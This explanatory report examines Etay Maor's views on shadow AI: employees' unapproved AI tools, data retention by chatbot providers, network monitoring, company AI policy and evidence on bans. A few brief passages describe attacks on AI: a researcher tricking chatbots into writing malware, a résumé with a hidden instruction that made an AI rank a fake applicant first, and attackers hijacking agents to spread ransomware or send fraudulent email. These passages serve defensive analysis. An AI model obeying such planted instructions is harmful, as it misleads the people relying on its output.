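# Etay Maor on shadow AI, company AI policy and defending organisations against AI-enabled threats

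## What Maor means by shadow AI and why he thinks it is dangerous

Etay Maor is vice president of threat intelligence at Cato Networks, a network-security company, and a founding member of Cato CTRL, its threat research team. He joined Cato in 2021 and was its chief security strategist in 2025. He had his present title by March 2026, when he, Cherny and Simonovich published *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report*. Earlier he managed malware research and intelligence teams at RSA Security, led breach-response training and security research at Trusteer, which IBM bought, and was chief security officer of IntSights, now part of Rapid7. He is also an adjunct professor at Boston College. Cato sells a cloud service that carries companies' network traffic and applies security checks to it, so Maor has a commercial interest in the problem he describes. He also approaches the problem as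 someone who studies attackers. In March 2025 Cato CTRL reported that one of its researchers, who had no experience of writing malware, had tricked popular chatbots into producing some.

By shadow AI Maor means AI tools that employees use at work without the IT department's approval. He explained the idea at length in *How Shadow AI puts your data at risk*, a November 2025 interview on Computerworld's Today in Tech. The term adapts the older "shadow IT", which covers any software or hardware that staff use without approval, such as a personal cloud-storage account. Maor thinks the two problems are largely the same. The IT department cannot patch or monitor a tool it does not know about, and it does not know where the company's data has gone.

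Shadow AI includes more than the famous chatbots. Maor's SecurityWeek article *Beware Of Shadow AI* lists applications that Cato found in use at organisations, including the meeting note-takers Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai, a people-search engine and an app that takes body measurements. A note-taker can collect company information all day without anyone pasting in a document.

*What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024), an explainer for IBM, defines the term almost exactly as Maor does, but separates it from shadow IT by its effects on data management, outputs and decisions. A file in an employee's personal cloud storage mostly just stays there. If the employee gives the same file to an AI tool, the provider may use it to train a model, and the tool returns text that the employee then acts on.

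### How well-meaning employees create the risk

Maor thinks most shadow AI comes from people wanting to work faster, not from malice. He describes five ways they get their employers into trouble.

Some employees do not notice that they are using AI, because a familiar product has added it. Maor's example is a file-conversion website with a new AI assistant, where an employee who only wants a different file format gives the document to a model the company does not control. Others knowingly give AI tools contracts, code or customer data without reading the terms of use. Many sign in with a personal Google or Microsoft account, so their employer cannot see the conversation. Some copy answers into their work without checking them. Others connect an AI tool to Google Drive, Slack or Notion through an unapproved integration, which Maor calls shadow automation. Unlike pasting, an integration can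 keep transferring data after the employee has stopped thinking about it.

There is outside evidence for two of these habits. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 67% of users who access AI services from corporate devices use non-corporate accounts. Verizon also examined 858,440 events from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data leaving an organisation, and found that employees submitted source code to outside AI tools more often than any other type of data. These events are policy violations, which do not necessarily mean that anyone stole or misused the code.

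Verizon's report also found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on corporate devices, "authorized or not". The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described the 45% as employee use of unapproved AI, triple the year before. But the figure includes approved use, and the share that is shadow AI is unknown.

Maor's five habits also do not quite match his definition. An employee can copy an unchecked answer from a tool the company pays for, and the surprise AI feature may turn up inside software that IT approved years ago. Approving a tool settles who is responsible for it but does not ensure that people use it safely, so a company could remove every unapproved application and still have much of the problem.

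Maor argues that these habits lead to three harms. The first is data leakage. The second is violations of laws such as the GDPR (the European Union's data-protection regulation) and HIPAA (the American law on health records), or of security standards such as ISO 27001. The third is what he calls security blind spots, where attackers can exploit applications the security team cannot see. Blind spots make the other two harms harder to deal with, because a company that does not know a customer record has leaked cannot ask for its deletion or report the loss.

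### What happens to a pasted document

Maor warns that an employee who puts proprietary data into a random AI tool "may be training someone else's model" with the company's intellectual property. To test this claim, suppose an analyst pastes a draft customer contract into ChatGPT, using a free personal account, and asks for a summary.

OpenAI stores the text on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. The chat stays in the account until the analyst deletes it, and deletion then takes up to 30 days. OpenAI may keep the text longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already unlinked the text from the account. If the analyst uploaded the contract as a file, ChatGPT may hold a separately saved copy. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting the chat does not delete that copy. In 2025 a federal court order required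 OpenAI to preserve deleted and temporary chats from certain accounts for roughly five months, according to WitnessAI's *Does ChatGPT store your data*.

People may also read the contract. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to look at user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request or handle a legal matter. They may also look at it to improve the models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI asks consumers not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used."

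On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, the setting that shares conversations for training is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, but users can turn it off. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. That does little to protect a business, because a contract's prices and penalty clauses are not personal information.

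It is harder to judge whether a stranger could later extract the contract from the model. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* stresses that models learn general patterns and do not store text like a database. Yet Anthropic also trains its Claude models not to repeat personal data they may have picked up in training, which would be unnecessary if models never reproduced their training data. For one contract pasted once, it seems more likely that somebody would steal the analyst's password and read the saved chat. The employer does not administer the account, so it cannot delete the chat and may never learn that it exists.

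All of this depends on the type of account. For Claude, the consumer rules on storage are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and the business rules are in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Account | Training on chats | Retention of chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (OpenAI) | On by default; the user can turn it off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
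| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise (OpenAI) | Off by default | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (Anthropic) | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | Off by default | Indefinite, unless the customer sets a limit |

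The defaults have exceptions. If a consumer presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, either company may train on the conversation, even if they have opted out. Anthropic applies the same rule to its business products and keeps the feedback for up to five years, though an administrator on a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the button. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and use it to train safety models. Opting out also doesn't always prevent people from reading chats. Google still uses human reviewers to help protect its service when a Gemini user has turned off the setting that keeps their activity.

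So Maor's warning, qualified by "may", is correct for the analyst using a personal ChatGPT account with default settings. For a personal Claude account, whether it is correct depends mainly on the settings the user chose. For a company workspace from either provider, it is wrong by default. Elsewhere in the interview, he overstates the risk by dropping the "may" and describing leakage as confidential information that ends up training public models.

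He may also be emphasising the wrong risk. A business account switches training off and gives the employer some control over access and retention, though it does not necessarily mean shorter storage, as the table shows. On a personal account with training turned off, the contract is still stored on the provider's servers, behind a password the company did not set. Verizon's finding that two-thirds of users come in through non-corporate accounts therefore matters more than the training setting.

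### What breach data show

The best figures on the damage come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study. IBM is independent of Cato, but it also sells security and AI-governance products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. For the latest edition, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million.

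Shadow AI was involved in 43% of incidents, more than double the share a year earlier (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the earlier share as 20% and puts the average cost of these incidents at $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million. The consequences match Maor's list fairly well. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise and 42% disrupted operations. In about one in five, the organisation paid a regulatory fine.

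The 43% figure supports Maor, but it doesn't measure how likely a company with shadow AI is to suffer a breach, because every organisation in the sample had already had one. An unapproved tool can also be "involved" in an incident without having caused it. In Verizon's separate data, the share of employees regularly using AI on corporate devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. With that many more people using AI, more breaches would involve it even if each user were no more dangerous than before.

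Comparing shadow AI breaches with the $4.99 million average understates the cost gap, because that average already includes them. If they make up 43% of the sample, the remaining breaches averaged about $4.7 million, nearly $700,000 less than those involving shadow AI. A comparison of averages cannot establish how much of that difference shadow AI caused, because large companies probably have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

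### Has AI replaced people as the weakest link?

Security professionals often call humans the weakest link. Maor gives the usual reasons: people make mistakes, they are easy to manipulate, their behaviour is hard to change, and some are insiders who can do harm. He argues that AI has inherited all of these weaknesses and is now the weakest link. However, he describes AI's behaviour as hard to predict rather than hard to change, and that problem calls for different remedies, such as testing and limits instead of the training that people need.

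Maor argues that AI systems can be manipulated through prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them. He says his students added a fake résumé containing a hidden instruction to 24 real ones from doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the AI system ranked the fake applicant first. This classroom demonstration is good evidence that prompt injection can work, but it doesn't show how often it does.

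How well the analogy holds depends on what the AI can access. The chatbot that received the analyst's contract can be wrong, and a hidden instruction in the contract could distort its summary. But a chatbot with no connections to other systems can only return text to the person who asked. The insider comparison is the weakest part of the analogy. Maor reasons that a tool fed with proprietary data has insider knowledge, which an attacker could exploit by breaching the tool. But the chatbot has no login to the company's network and cannot open files it wasn't given, so it is more like an outside supplier that holds copies of the company's documents. That is a serious exposure, but companies already know how to limit it through contracts and control over what they send out.

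An AI agent takes actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as producing text, so it needs access to the user's accounts and files. Maor (2025), in *2025 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report*, pointed out that an attacker who controls an agent could deploy ransomware if the agent has access to a file system, or send fraudulent messages in the user's name if it has access to email. The comparison with an insider is almost literal here, and the danger grows with the agent's permissions, a risk Maor calls excessive agency. Shadow automation can turn a harmless chatbot into such an agent when an employee connects it to the company's Slack.

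Even so, the breach data do not yet support the ranking implied by "weakest". Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and found a human element in 62% of them, up slightly from 60%. In IBM's much smaller sample, just over 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%), which are old problems in the software around the model. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists prompt injection among the most expensive incidents, at an average of $5.89 million, so Maor is right to take it seriously. But the two studies count different things, and the categories overlap, since an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot is also a human element, and Maor's own five habits all concern what people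 do.

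## How companies can see which AI tools employees use

Maor assumes that employees are already using unapproved AI tools, so he wants companies to find out which ones before they write rules. On Today in Tech, the host described a company that emails its staff to ask which AI tools they use and, six months later, sends out a list of permitted ones. Employees whose preferred tool isn't on the list keep using it in secret. Maor agreed that the company should have started by observing what people did.

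Maor organises this work as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which he applies to security teams in SecurityWeek's *Applying the OODA Loop to Solve the Shadow AI Problem*. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed the loop for fighter pilots, who repeat the four steps continuously, according to Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025). To observe, a security team monitors the network, audits AI use and looks for signs such as a huge unexplained upload to OpenAI. To orient itself, it checks each tool against the company's security requirements and ranks the tools by risk and business value. It then decides who may use which tools, and with what data. To act, it enforces those decisions on every user and device, and formally adopts any unapproved tool that has proved valuable. The team then repeats the loop, because new tools keep appearing.

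Observing employees' AI use before enforcing policies can help a company find gaps in its approved tools. If half the legal department uses the same unapproved summariser, the approved tools probably lack something, and the company would not learn that from a ban. But Maor goes too far when he says that a company needs visibility before enforcing "any policies". A hospital can tell staff to keep patient records out of personal chatbot accounts without first surveying its network, and staff may paste in records while it waits. Observation matters more for decisions about particular tools.

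### From the laptop to the dashboard

Maor recommends monitoring employees' AI use with secure web gateways, DLP software and secure access service edge (SASE) platforms, the type of network service that Cato sells. Suppose the analyst again pastes the draft contract into a personal ChatGPT account, this time on a company laptop that sends its traffic through a SASE service.

ChatGPT, like nearly every website, encrypts its traffic with a protocol called TLS. Without decrypting that traffic, the company can usually see which domain the laptop contacted, when, and how much data it sent. The company can then tell that the analyst uses ChatGPT, but it can't read the contract.

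A cloud access security broker (CASB) matches the traffic to a catalogue of online applications. Cato's catalogue contained more than 950 generative AI applications in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks introduces controls to manage shadow AI use in enterprises* (2025). Waizel and Malkevich (2025) explain in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* that Cato keeps the catalogue current by looking for new tools in its customers' anonymised traffic. A CASB may miss a tool that is not yet in its catalogue.

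The CASB can also tell a company account from a personal one, and a question from a file upload, but it generally needs decrypted traffic to do so. Akamai, which also sells security products, found that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place through personal identities. In another 14%, employees used a company email address with a personal AI licence, so a company address doesn't prove that the employer's contract with the AI provider covers the conversation.

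TLS inspection lets the SASE service read the content. The service ends the laptop's encrypted connection, examines the text, and opens a second encrypted connection to ChatGPT. This works because the IT department has set up the laptop to trust the service's certificate. Maor acknowledges in *Five ways SASE helps with TLS inspection*, a February 2026 SC Media column, that many applications stop working under inspection. IT teams therefore maintain long lists of exceptions. Cato's product automates the choice by inspecting only applications and domains known to be safe to inspect and letting all other traffic through unread.

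DLP software then classifies the decrypted text. Cato's version recognises categories such as personal information, financial data and credit-card numbers. Card numbers are easy to detect because they have a fixed format. The analyst's contract is harder because a penalty clause looks much like other business prose, and the software may not recognise it if an employee paraphrases it. In February 2026 Cato could block an upload to an AI tool, but using optical character recognition to read text in files and images was still on its roadmap, according to Cato Networks' *Professional Services AMA* (2026).

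### What network monitoring misses

The analyst could also photograph the contract with a personal phone and upload it to the ChatGPT app over the mobile network to get a summary. None of that traffic would reach the SASE service. Cato Networks sells a browser that applies a customer's policy on devices the customer does not manage. This helps when a contractor opens business applications in that browser, but it does not control the other apps on an employee's phone.

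AI features inside approved software are hard to detect from network traffic, because a laptop may contact the same domain after the company's document editor gains a "summarise" button as it did before. The supplier may then send the document to a model provider from its own servers, over a connection that doesn't pass through the customer's SASE service. Maor and colleagues advise companies to include embedded tools in their inventories, and Waizel and Malkevich list embedded apps among the channels that Cato's CASB can identify. But to find out where the supplier sends the data, a company has to ask the supplier or read its contract with them.

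Desktop tools can reach far more data than an employee would paste. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP for Data at Rest in the Age of Local AI* warns that a developer who opens a project in Cursor, an AI code editor, may expose passwords and customer data stored alongside the code. Palo Alto Networks, which competes with Cato, argues that traditional DLP on the computer misses this because nobody plugs in a USB drive or sends an email. If Cursor sends some of the code to a remote model, a SASE service might still inspect the connection. A model that runs entirely on the laptop may send nothing over the network, so the data stays on the laptop, but the company may not know that the tool exists.

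In October 2026 Cato introduced AI Endpoint for these cases, a program that runs on the employee's computer. According to Sencicle (2026), in *Cato Networks launches endpoint client*, it reads prompts and responses there and finds unapproved AI tools, including desktop applications and local agents. At the launch, the industry analyst Chris DePuy said that such applications and agents were creating blind spots for security teams that rely on network-centric controls. A customer testimonial in Cato Networks' *AI Security for End Users* credits Cato's position "at the top of the network" with catching every AI interaction, which is hard to reconcile with DePuy's statement.

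Software on the device has limits too. The company must be able to install it, which usually rules out personal phones. The software may also detect a tool without showing how it is used. Cato Networks explains in *Monitoring Local Agents* that its scanner can identify an installed agent, but customers must add separate software hooks to inspect what the agent does.

A procedure from the State University of New York (SUNY), which does not sell monitoring products, shows how a buyer might combine the two approaches without Cato. SUNY's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) starts with a Cloudflare dashboard that lists the most visited AI applications and breaks down data uploads by approval status. Staff then search a CrowdStrike inventory for AI software installed on the university's computers.

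### What monitoring costs employees

A company has to decrypt a great deal of unrelated traffic to find one leaked contract. Maor acknowledges in his SC Media column that TLS inspection exposes emails, personal data and financial transactions. He treats privacy mainly as a compliance problem, which he thinks an automated SASE service can solve, but employees might reasonably object to inspection even when it is legal.

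Napoli (2024) writes in *Revolutionizing TLS Inspection* that Cato automatically exempts sensitive healthcare, finance and government sites from TLS inspection. This protects an employee who logs in to a bank but does little for one who asks ChatGPT about a worrying lump, because ChatGPT is the kind of site the company wants to inspect.

Cato advertises that its AI security product analyses every prompt and response and keeps audit trails for investigations. Its dashboards list the users who share the most sensitive data. When the software cannot identify who is running a local agent, it uses detected email addresses to find activity by "personal and shadow users". An employer that turns on all these features may accumulate an archive of employees' private questions, which it then has to protect from attackers and curious administrators.

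A company could start with a rough inventory based on domain names and data volumes, which it can collect without decryption. It could then inspect content only for the tools or departments it is most worried about. This would miss some leaks, but it seems compatible with Maor's loop, because a security team at the observe step needs to know which tools people use before it needs to read their prompts.

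### How many companies are looking

Most companies do not closely monitor their employees' AI use, according to a survey of more than 600 IT leaders in North America, Asia-Pacific and Japan, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Cato Networks' December 2025 press release, *Shadow AI Governance Lags as AI Adoption Soars*, reported that 61% had found unauthorised AI tools, but only 26% had solutions to monitor AI use. It also reported that 69% lacked a formal tracking system and 13% considered their organisation's management of shadow AI risks "highly effective".

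*The Shadow AI reality* (Oaks, 2025), a post on Cato's blog, explains that the 69% without a formal system includes organisations that rely on occasional audits. The press release puts the share that either don't track AI use or deal with it reactively at 49%. The main figures also imply that at least 35% of respondents had found unauthorised tools without a monitoring solution, since 61% had found such tools and only 26% had a solution. Those companies may have missed many other tools.

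Neither the press release nor Oaks's post gives a sampling method, so it is unclear whom the 600 respondents represent or whether they were Cato's customers. Oaks invites readers to take Cato's next survey for free merchandise. If Cato recruited for this survey in the same way, it reached people who already read a security vendor's blog. The two accounts also disagree about one result. The press release describes productivity as the main use case for AI adoption for 71% of respondents, whereas Oaks presents it as the main reason employees use *unapproved* tools.

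Other surveys make Cato's 61% figure believable. Gartner, a research and advisory firm that does not sell monitoring software, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, according to *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans*. Gartner's figure includes suspected use, so it should be higher than Cato's. ManageEngine, which sells IT-management software, reported that 70% of IT leaders had identified unauthorised AI use, even though 91% of organisations said they had AI policies. These numbers depend on how hard managers have looked, because a company that has found no shadow AI may be unable to detect it.

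### What Cato's traffic figures count

Network records don't depend on managers' answers. Waizel and Malkevich analysed generative AI traffic on Cato's platform in March 2025 and found that Cursor, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT accounted for 76% of flows (a flow is roughly one connection between two computers). Cursor alone produced 39.5% of flows, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services made up 69% of the data volume.

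Cursor probably leads because a code editor that contacts a model repeatedly while a developer types can open far more connections than ChatGPT does for someone who asks it a few questions a day. When Waizel and Malkevich looked at user accounts instead, they singled out Copilot, ChatGPT and OpenAI's services, which together accounted for 51% of activity.

None of these measures shows how much of the activity was shadow AI. Many companies pay for Copilot, and the published percentages do not separate approved from unapproved use. The amount of data also doesn't show how sensitive it is, since a holiday photo takes up more space than a database password. Waizel and Malkevich nevertheless take OpenAI's large share of the data to suggest "potential exposure of sensitive information".

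Cato may be able to produce better evidence. Two days before it published the study, it launched the dashboard that Waizel and Malkevich describe, which records whether a company blocks, monitors or allows each application and which types of sensitive data have triggered violations. Totals from many customers would come much closer to measuring shadow AI than a count of connections does.

The adoption figures in Cato's threat reports have a similar weakness. Maor's 2025 report covered the growing use of AI applications during 2024. Cato Networks' *Cato CTRL SASE Threat Report Q3 2024* (2024) reports that 2,336 "unique accounts" used Copilot, 2,129 used ChatGPT and 1,510 used Gemini. The data came from just over 2,500 customers, so an "account" is probably a customer company, not a person. Bodygram, the body-measurement app on Maor's list, came sixth with 825. It seems unlikely that staff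 at a third of Cato's customers used it for work. Cato may also have counted visits to clothing shops' websites that had the app built in.

By the last quarter of 2025, 20 of the 25 industries Cato tracks had adoption rates of 90% or more, according to Cato Networks' *2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report* (2026). Use of the five leading applications (Copilot, OpenAI, Gemini, Grammarly and Perplexity) also rose during the year. These figures support Maor's advice to assume that AI is already present, though again they do not separate approved from unapproved use.

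### Does TLS inspection block more attacks?

In his SC Media column, Maor cites an analysis of 1.46 trillion network flows across 2,500 enterprises. Only 3% of the companies inspected all relevant TLS sessions, he writes, and organisations that enable inspection block 52% more malicious traffic than those without it. The figures come from Cato's Q3 2024 report, so they describe Cato's own customers between July and September 2024. Maor did not date the figures, which were 16 months old when he used them.

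Cato reports that 45% of "participating organizations" had enabled TLS inspection and that "even then" only 3% inspected everything relevant. It is unclear whether the 3% is a share of all participants or only of those that had enabled inspection. In the second case, the share of all participants would be little more than 1%.

The 52% is a correlation. Companies choose whether to turn inspection on, and the ones that do may be larger, attract more attacks, or use stricter security settings generally. Any of these could increase the malicious traffic they block. Cato describes its methodology in one sentence, which gives the number of flows, the number of customers and the dates but doesn't mention adjusting for such differences. Inspection plausibly helps, since a scanner can catch more when it can read the traffic, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. A better test would measure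 the same companies before and after they turned inspection on, or turn it on at randomly chosen offices.

Cato also had a product to sell. Cato Networks (2024) published the report on 19 November 2024, launched Safe TLS Inspection the same day, and used the 52% figure to promote it. Maor's column recommends SASE, which is Cato's main business. The numbers may still be accurate, and few organisations without a network like Cato's could collect them. But Cato decides which comparisons to publish, and outsiders don't have the underlying data to check them.

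Even if the 52% estimate were sound, it would tell a company little about shadow AI, because it covers malicious traffic and the analyst's contract leaves the company over an ordinary connection to a legitimate website. A simpler argument for inspection is that DLP software on the network cannot classify text it cannot read.

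## Rules for employee use of AI, and why Maor opposes bans

Maor thinks most companies make the mistake of forbidding every AI tool that IT hasn't approved. "Everyone becomes a hacker when a process gets in their way," he said on Today in Tech. Employees who believe a chatbot helps them do their jobs will keep using it and stop mentioning it, so the company can no longer see the activity it was worried about. He doesn't think any company can eliminate shadow AI, and he would settle for reducing the risk.

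Avoiding AI may also be risky. The host of a TechSpective podcast episode with Maor wrote that "the bigger threat might be not using AI at all" and presented this as a view they shared, though the written summary does not quote Maor. On Today in Tech, Maor said more narrowly that employees have heard for years that people who use AI will replace people who don't, so they naturally bring it to work. That explains why employees resist bans, but it doesn't show how much bans hurt a company. Many executives seem to agree with the host, though. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline shadow AI use, and that 62% of those executives privately thought its risk was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI.

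Maor's written advice is stricter. In his SecurityWeek article on shadow AI, he tells companies to block "unnecessary" AI applications and gives "block shadow apps regardless of user, location, device" as an example of a policy. Taken literally, that is the kind of ban he criticises in the interview. He probably means that a company should first supply approved tools that do the same job and then block the rest, which would make the two positions compatible.

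### Permission at four levels

Maor would have companies permit AI use under conditions instead of choosing to "allow or block" it. They would set these conditions at four levels: application (which tools people may use), user (which roles may use them), action (what users may do, such as ask questions but not upload files), and content (which data they may include).

Suppose a finance employee wants a chatbot to summarise a spreadsheet of customers' names, account numbers and overdue balances. The company has approved a public chatbot for general work and runs a separate assistant on its own cloud for customer data.

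| Level | The company's rule for the public chatbot | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Staff may use it | The employee can open the chatbot |
| User | Finance staff may use it; contractors may not | The employee can ask questions |
| Action | Users may not upload files | The security service blocks the spreadsheet |
| Content | Prompts may not contain personal or financial data | The service blocks any customer rows the employee pastes into the chat |

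The content rule is needed because an employee who can't upload a spreadsheet will probably try copying and pasting it. The on-screen warning then directs the employee to the company's own assistant. Maor suggests a message along the lines of "We see what you're trying to do. Here's a safe alternative." Unlike a ban on the public chatbot, these rules still let the employee ask it for a formula that adds up overdue balances by region, which reveals nothing about any customer.

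A company can enforce a plain ban with a simple web filter. The action and content rules generally require TLS inspection and DLP, or software on the employee's computer, and these methods have gaps and reduce employees' privacy. So Maor's policy allows more AI use than a ban does, but it involves reading employees' prompts and requires the kind of product Cato sells.

### Rules that employees can follow

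Maor wants a written AI policy to state five things:

- which tools the company allows
- what data employees can and cannot share
- who is responsible for approvals
- how employees must validate AI outputs
- what monitoring and enforcement exist

Above all, Maor wants the policy to explain why each rule exists, because people who don't understand a rule won't follow it. Knowing the reason also helps employees handle cases the rules don't cover. For example, a company might forbid spreadsheet uploads because it can't delete customer data from an outside provider's servers. An employee who knows this can work out that uploading a photo of the screen is no better.

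Maor complains that many companies publish a PDF, make people click a box to say they have read it, and think they are secure. Fortune's figures fit this complaint: 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% reported ever receiving a warning about AI policy. Semionovas's master's thesis, *Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2026), draws on ten interviews in six organisations. In them, managers often described rules as already in place, while employees found the same rules unclear or hard to locate.

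Maor wants training to use real examples instead of fear tactics. He also wants companies to provide sandboxes, controlled environments where staff can experiment with tools before a wider rollout, though he says very few do. To run this, he recommends a centre of excellence, a team drawn from several departments that evaluates tools, writes policies and offers training. He thinks a policy written by the security team alone will fail, and that leaving out lawyers or engineers creates its own risks. A committee can be slow, though, and participants in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure organisations, said that delays in deploying approved tools kept informal use going.

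Maor sorts companies into four levels of maturity: chaos, visibility, controlled use and "AI scale", where a company integrates AI responsibly across the business. He thinks most are still at the first level, reacting instead of planning. His six-step starter plan would take a company to roughly the third. Under the plan, the company accepts that shadow AI exists, finds out who uses which tools, separates low-risk tools from high-risk ones, approves safe tools, keeps sensitive data out of public models, and educates its staff. The order is sensible because employees already have approved tools when the company restricts what they can put into public models.

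### Governance inside the company

Maor mainly uses "governance" to mean rules inside an organisation. He treats public law as something companies must comply with. For example, he and his colleagues recommend AI policies that match a company's risk tolerance and regulatory requirements. TechSpective's host lists regulation among the topics of their conversation but attributes no view on it to Maor.

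The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide from 2023, is broader, covering harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation using AI. Maor names NIST among the accepted frameworks in SecurityWeek's *Will AI-SPM Become the Standard Security Layer for Safe AI Adoption?*, and his advice overlaps with NIST's on taking inventory, assigning responsibility and monitoring. But his advice offers much less to people affected by AI outputs. If the finance employee uses the summary to decide whose credit to cut, an error could hurt a customer even though no data leaked. Maor's rule on validating outputs might catch the error, and his article on shadow AI recommends audits for bias. However, he treats discrimination mainly as a legal risk to the company, and his five-part policy gives the customer no way to learn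 that AI was involved or to challenge the result. Cato Networks' *AI Security Policy* leaves ethics, fairness and transparency to a separate, broader AI policy, which a company following Maor's advice would still have to write.

### Do employees ignore bans?

The best-known evidence for Maor's argument is Software AG's *Chasing Shadows* (2024), a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. About half of those who used personal or other non-company AI tools (46%, according to Abdullahi 2024) would continue even if their employer banned the tools. Software AG also found that 75% of knowledge workers used AI and that just over half of those used non-company tools, so those who would defy a ban are only about a fifth of all knowledge workers. Roughly half of the people using such tools did not say they would defy a ban, which suggests that a ban would have some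 effect.

Other surveys give different answers. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports on a survey of 1,017 American desk workers with degrees who had used AI in the past year. Only 28.3% said they would keep using it under a ban, and another 14.5% said they might. The consulting firm BCG (2025) found that 54% would use AI tools "even if not authorized", but using a tool without permission is less serious than using one the employer has banned.

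People's past actions are better evidence than their stated intentions. The software company PagerDuty (2026) surveyed office professionals at large organisations and found that 66% of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. Of these, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted breaking their employer's AI policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. These figures support Maor's claim that rules can lead employees to hide their AI use. They don't show that bans fail, because they don't compare companies that ban AI with similar companies that allow it.

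Technical blocks are harder to evade than written rules, but some employees still get around them. UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*, based on a survey of 500 security leaders and 1,000 employees, reports that 45% of workers found workarounds to blocked applications. The other 55% presumably includes people who gave up and people who never encountered a block.

Italy's nationwide block of ChatGPT in 2023 was closer to an experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week, which is some evidence that people are less productive without AI. However, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that individual productivity recovered fairly quickly. Searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the block and faded over the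 next three. The drop in searches could mean that people had found a way around the block or had given up, but the recovery in output makes the first explanation more likely. A company has more control than the Italian government did because it can stop employees from installing a VPN on their work laptops, though not on their phones.

Bans can also harm some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals who used AI secretly under total bans. One participant said it was awkward to navigate back to a chat message during a meeting while colleagues waited. Maor's user level could accommodate these employees, since a company can permit a tool for particular people only.

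### Do approved tools and training help?

If Maor is right, employees should abandon unapproved tools once they have good approved ones. Traffic data from Netskope, a competitor of Cato, seem to support this. Netskope's 2026 Cloud and Threat Report shows that the share of generative AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts their organisation managed rose from 25% to 62%.

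But the number of users tripled over the same period. For every 100 users a year earlier, 78 had personal accounts. There would now be 300 users, and 47% of them, or 141, would have personal accounts. By this rough calculation, the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80%, even as their share fell. Approved accounts may have kept many new users from signing up privately, but Netskope's figures don't show that shadow AI shrank. The share of people who used both kinds of account also rose, from 4% to 9%, so some employees with an approved account still wanted something else.

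The approved tool may be worse than the alternatives. The Journal of Accountancy reports a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Even a good tool won't satisfy everyone, since 53% of Software AG's respondents preferred to choose their own.

The evidence on training is more awkward for Maor. SC Media quotes UpGuard's finding that people who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. UpGuard concluded that training and literacy increase shadow AI use, but its survey can't establish that. People who use AI all day have more reason to learn the rules, and they may be more confident about breaking them.

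Training might still make unapproved use safer. Software AG found that everyday users of AI were 50% more likely than occasional users to check data usage policies and 65% more likely to run security scans. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at work, found that privacy concerns strongly reduced use among people whose employers had no AI policy. It recommends mandatory education over strict restrictions and warns that bans could push employees towards less vetted tools, though it did not measure this effect. A company could test whether training works by training some departments a few months before others and comparing what they send to AI tools.

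### When blocking makes sense

The case for blocking AI tools is strongest where a single leak would be intolerable. Kaspersky, another security company, argues that a ban may be the only option for some highly regulated industries and for business units with extremely sensitive data. Its sample policy bars financial and medical data from every external AI service, even through a company-run proxy that removes sensitive details. The policy allows the same data in AI tools on the company's own computers or a trusted cloud if the chief information security officer approves.

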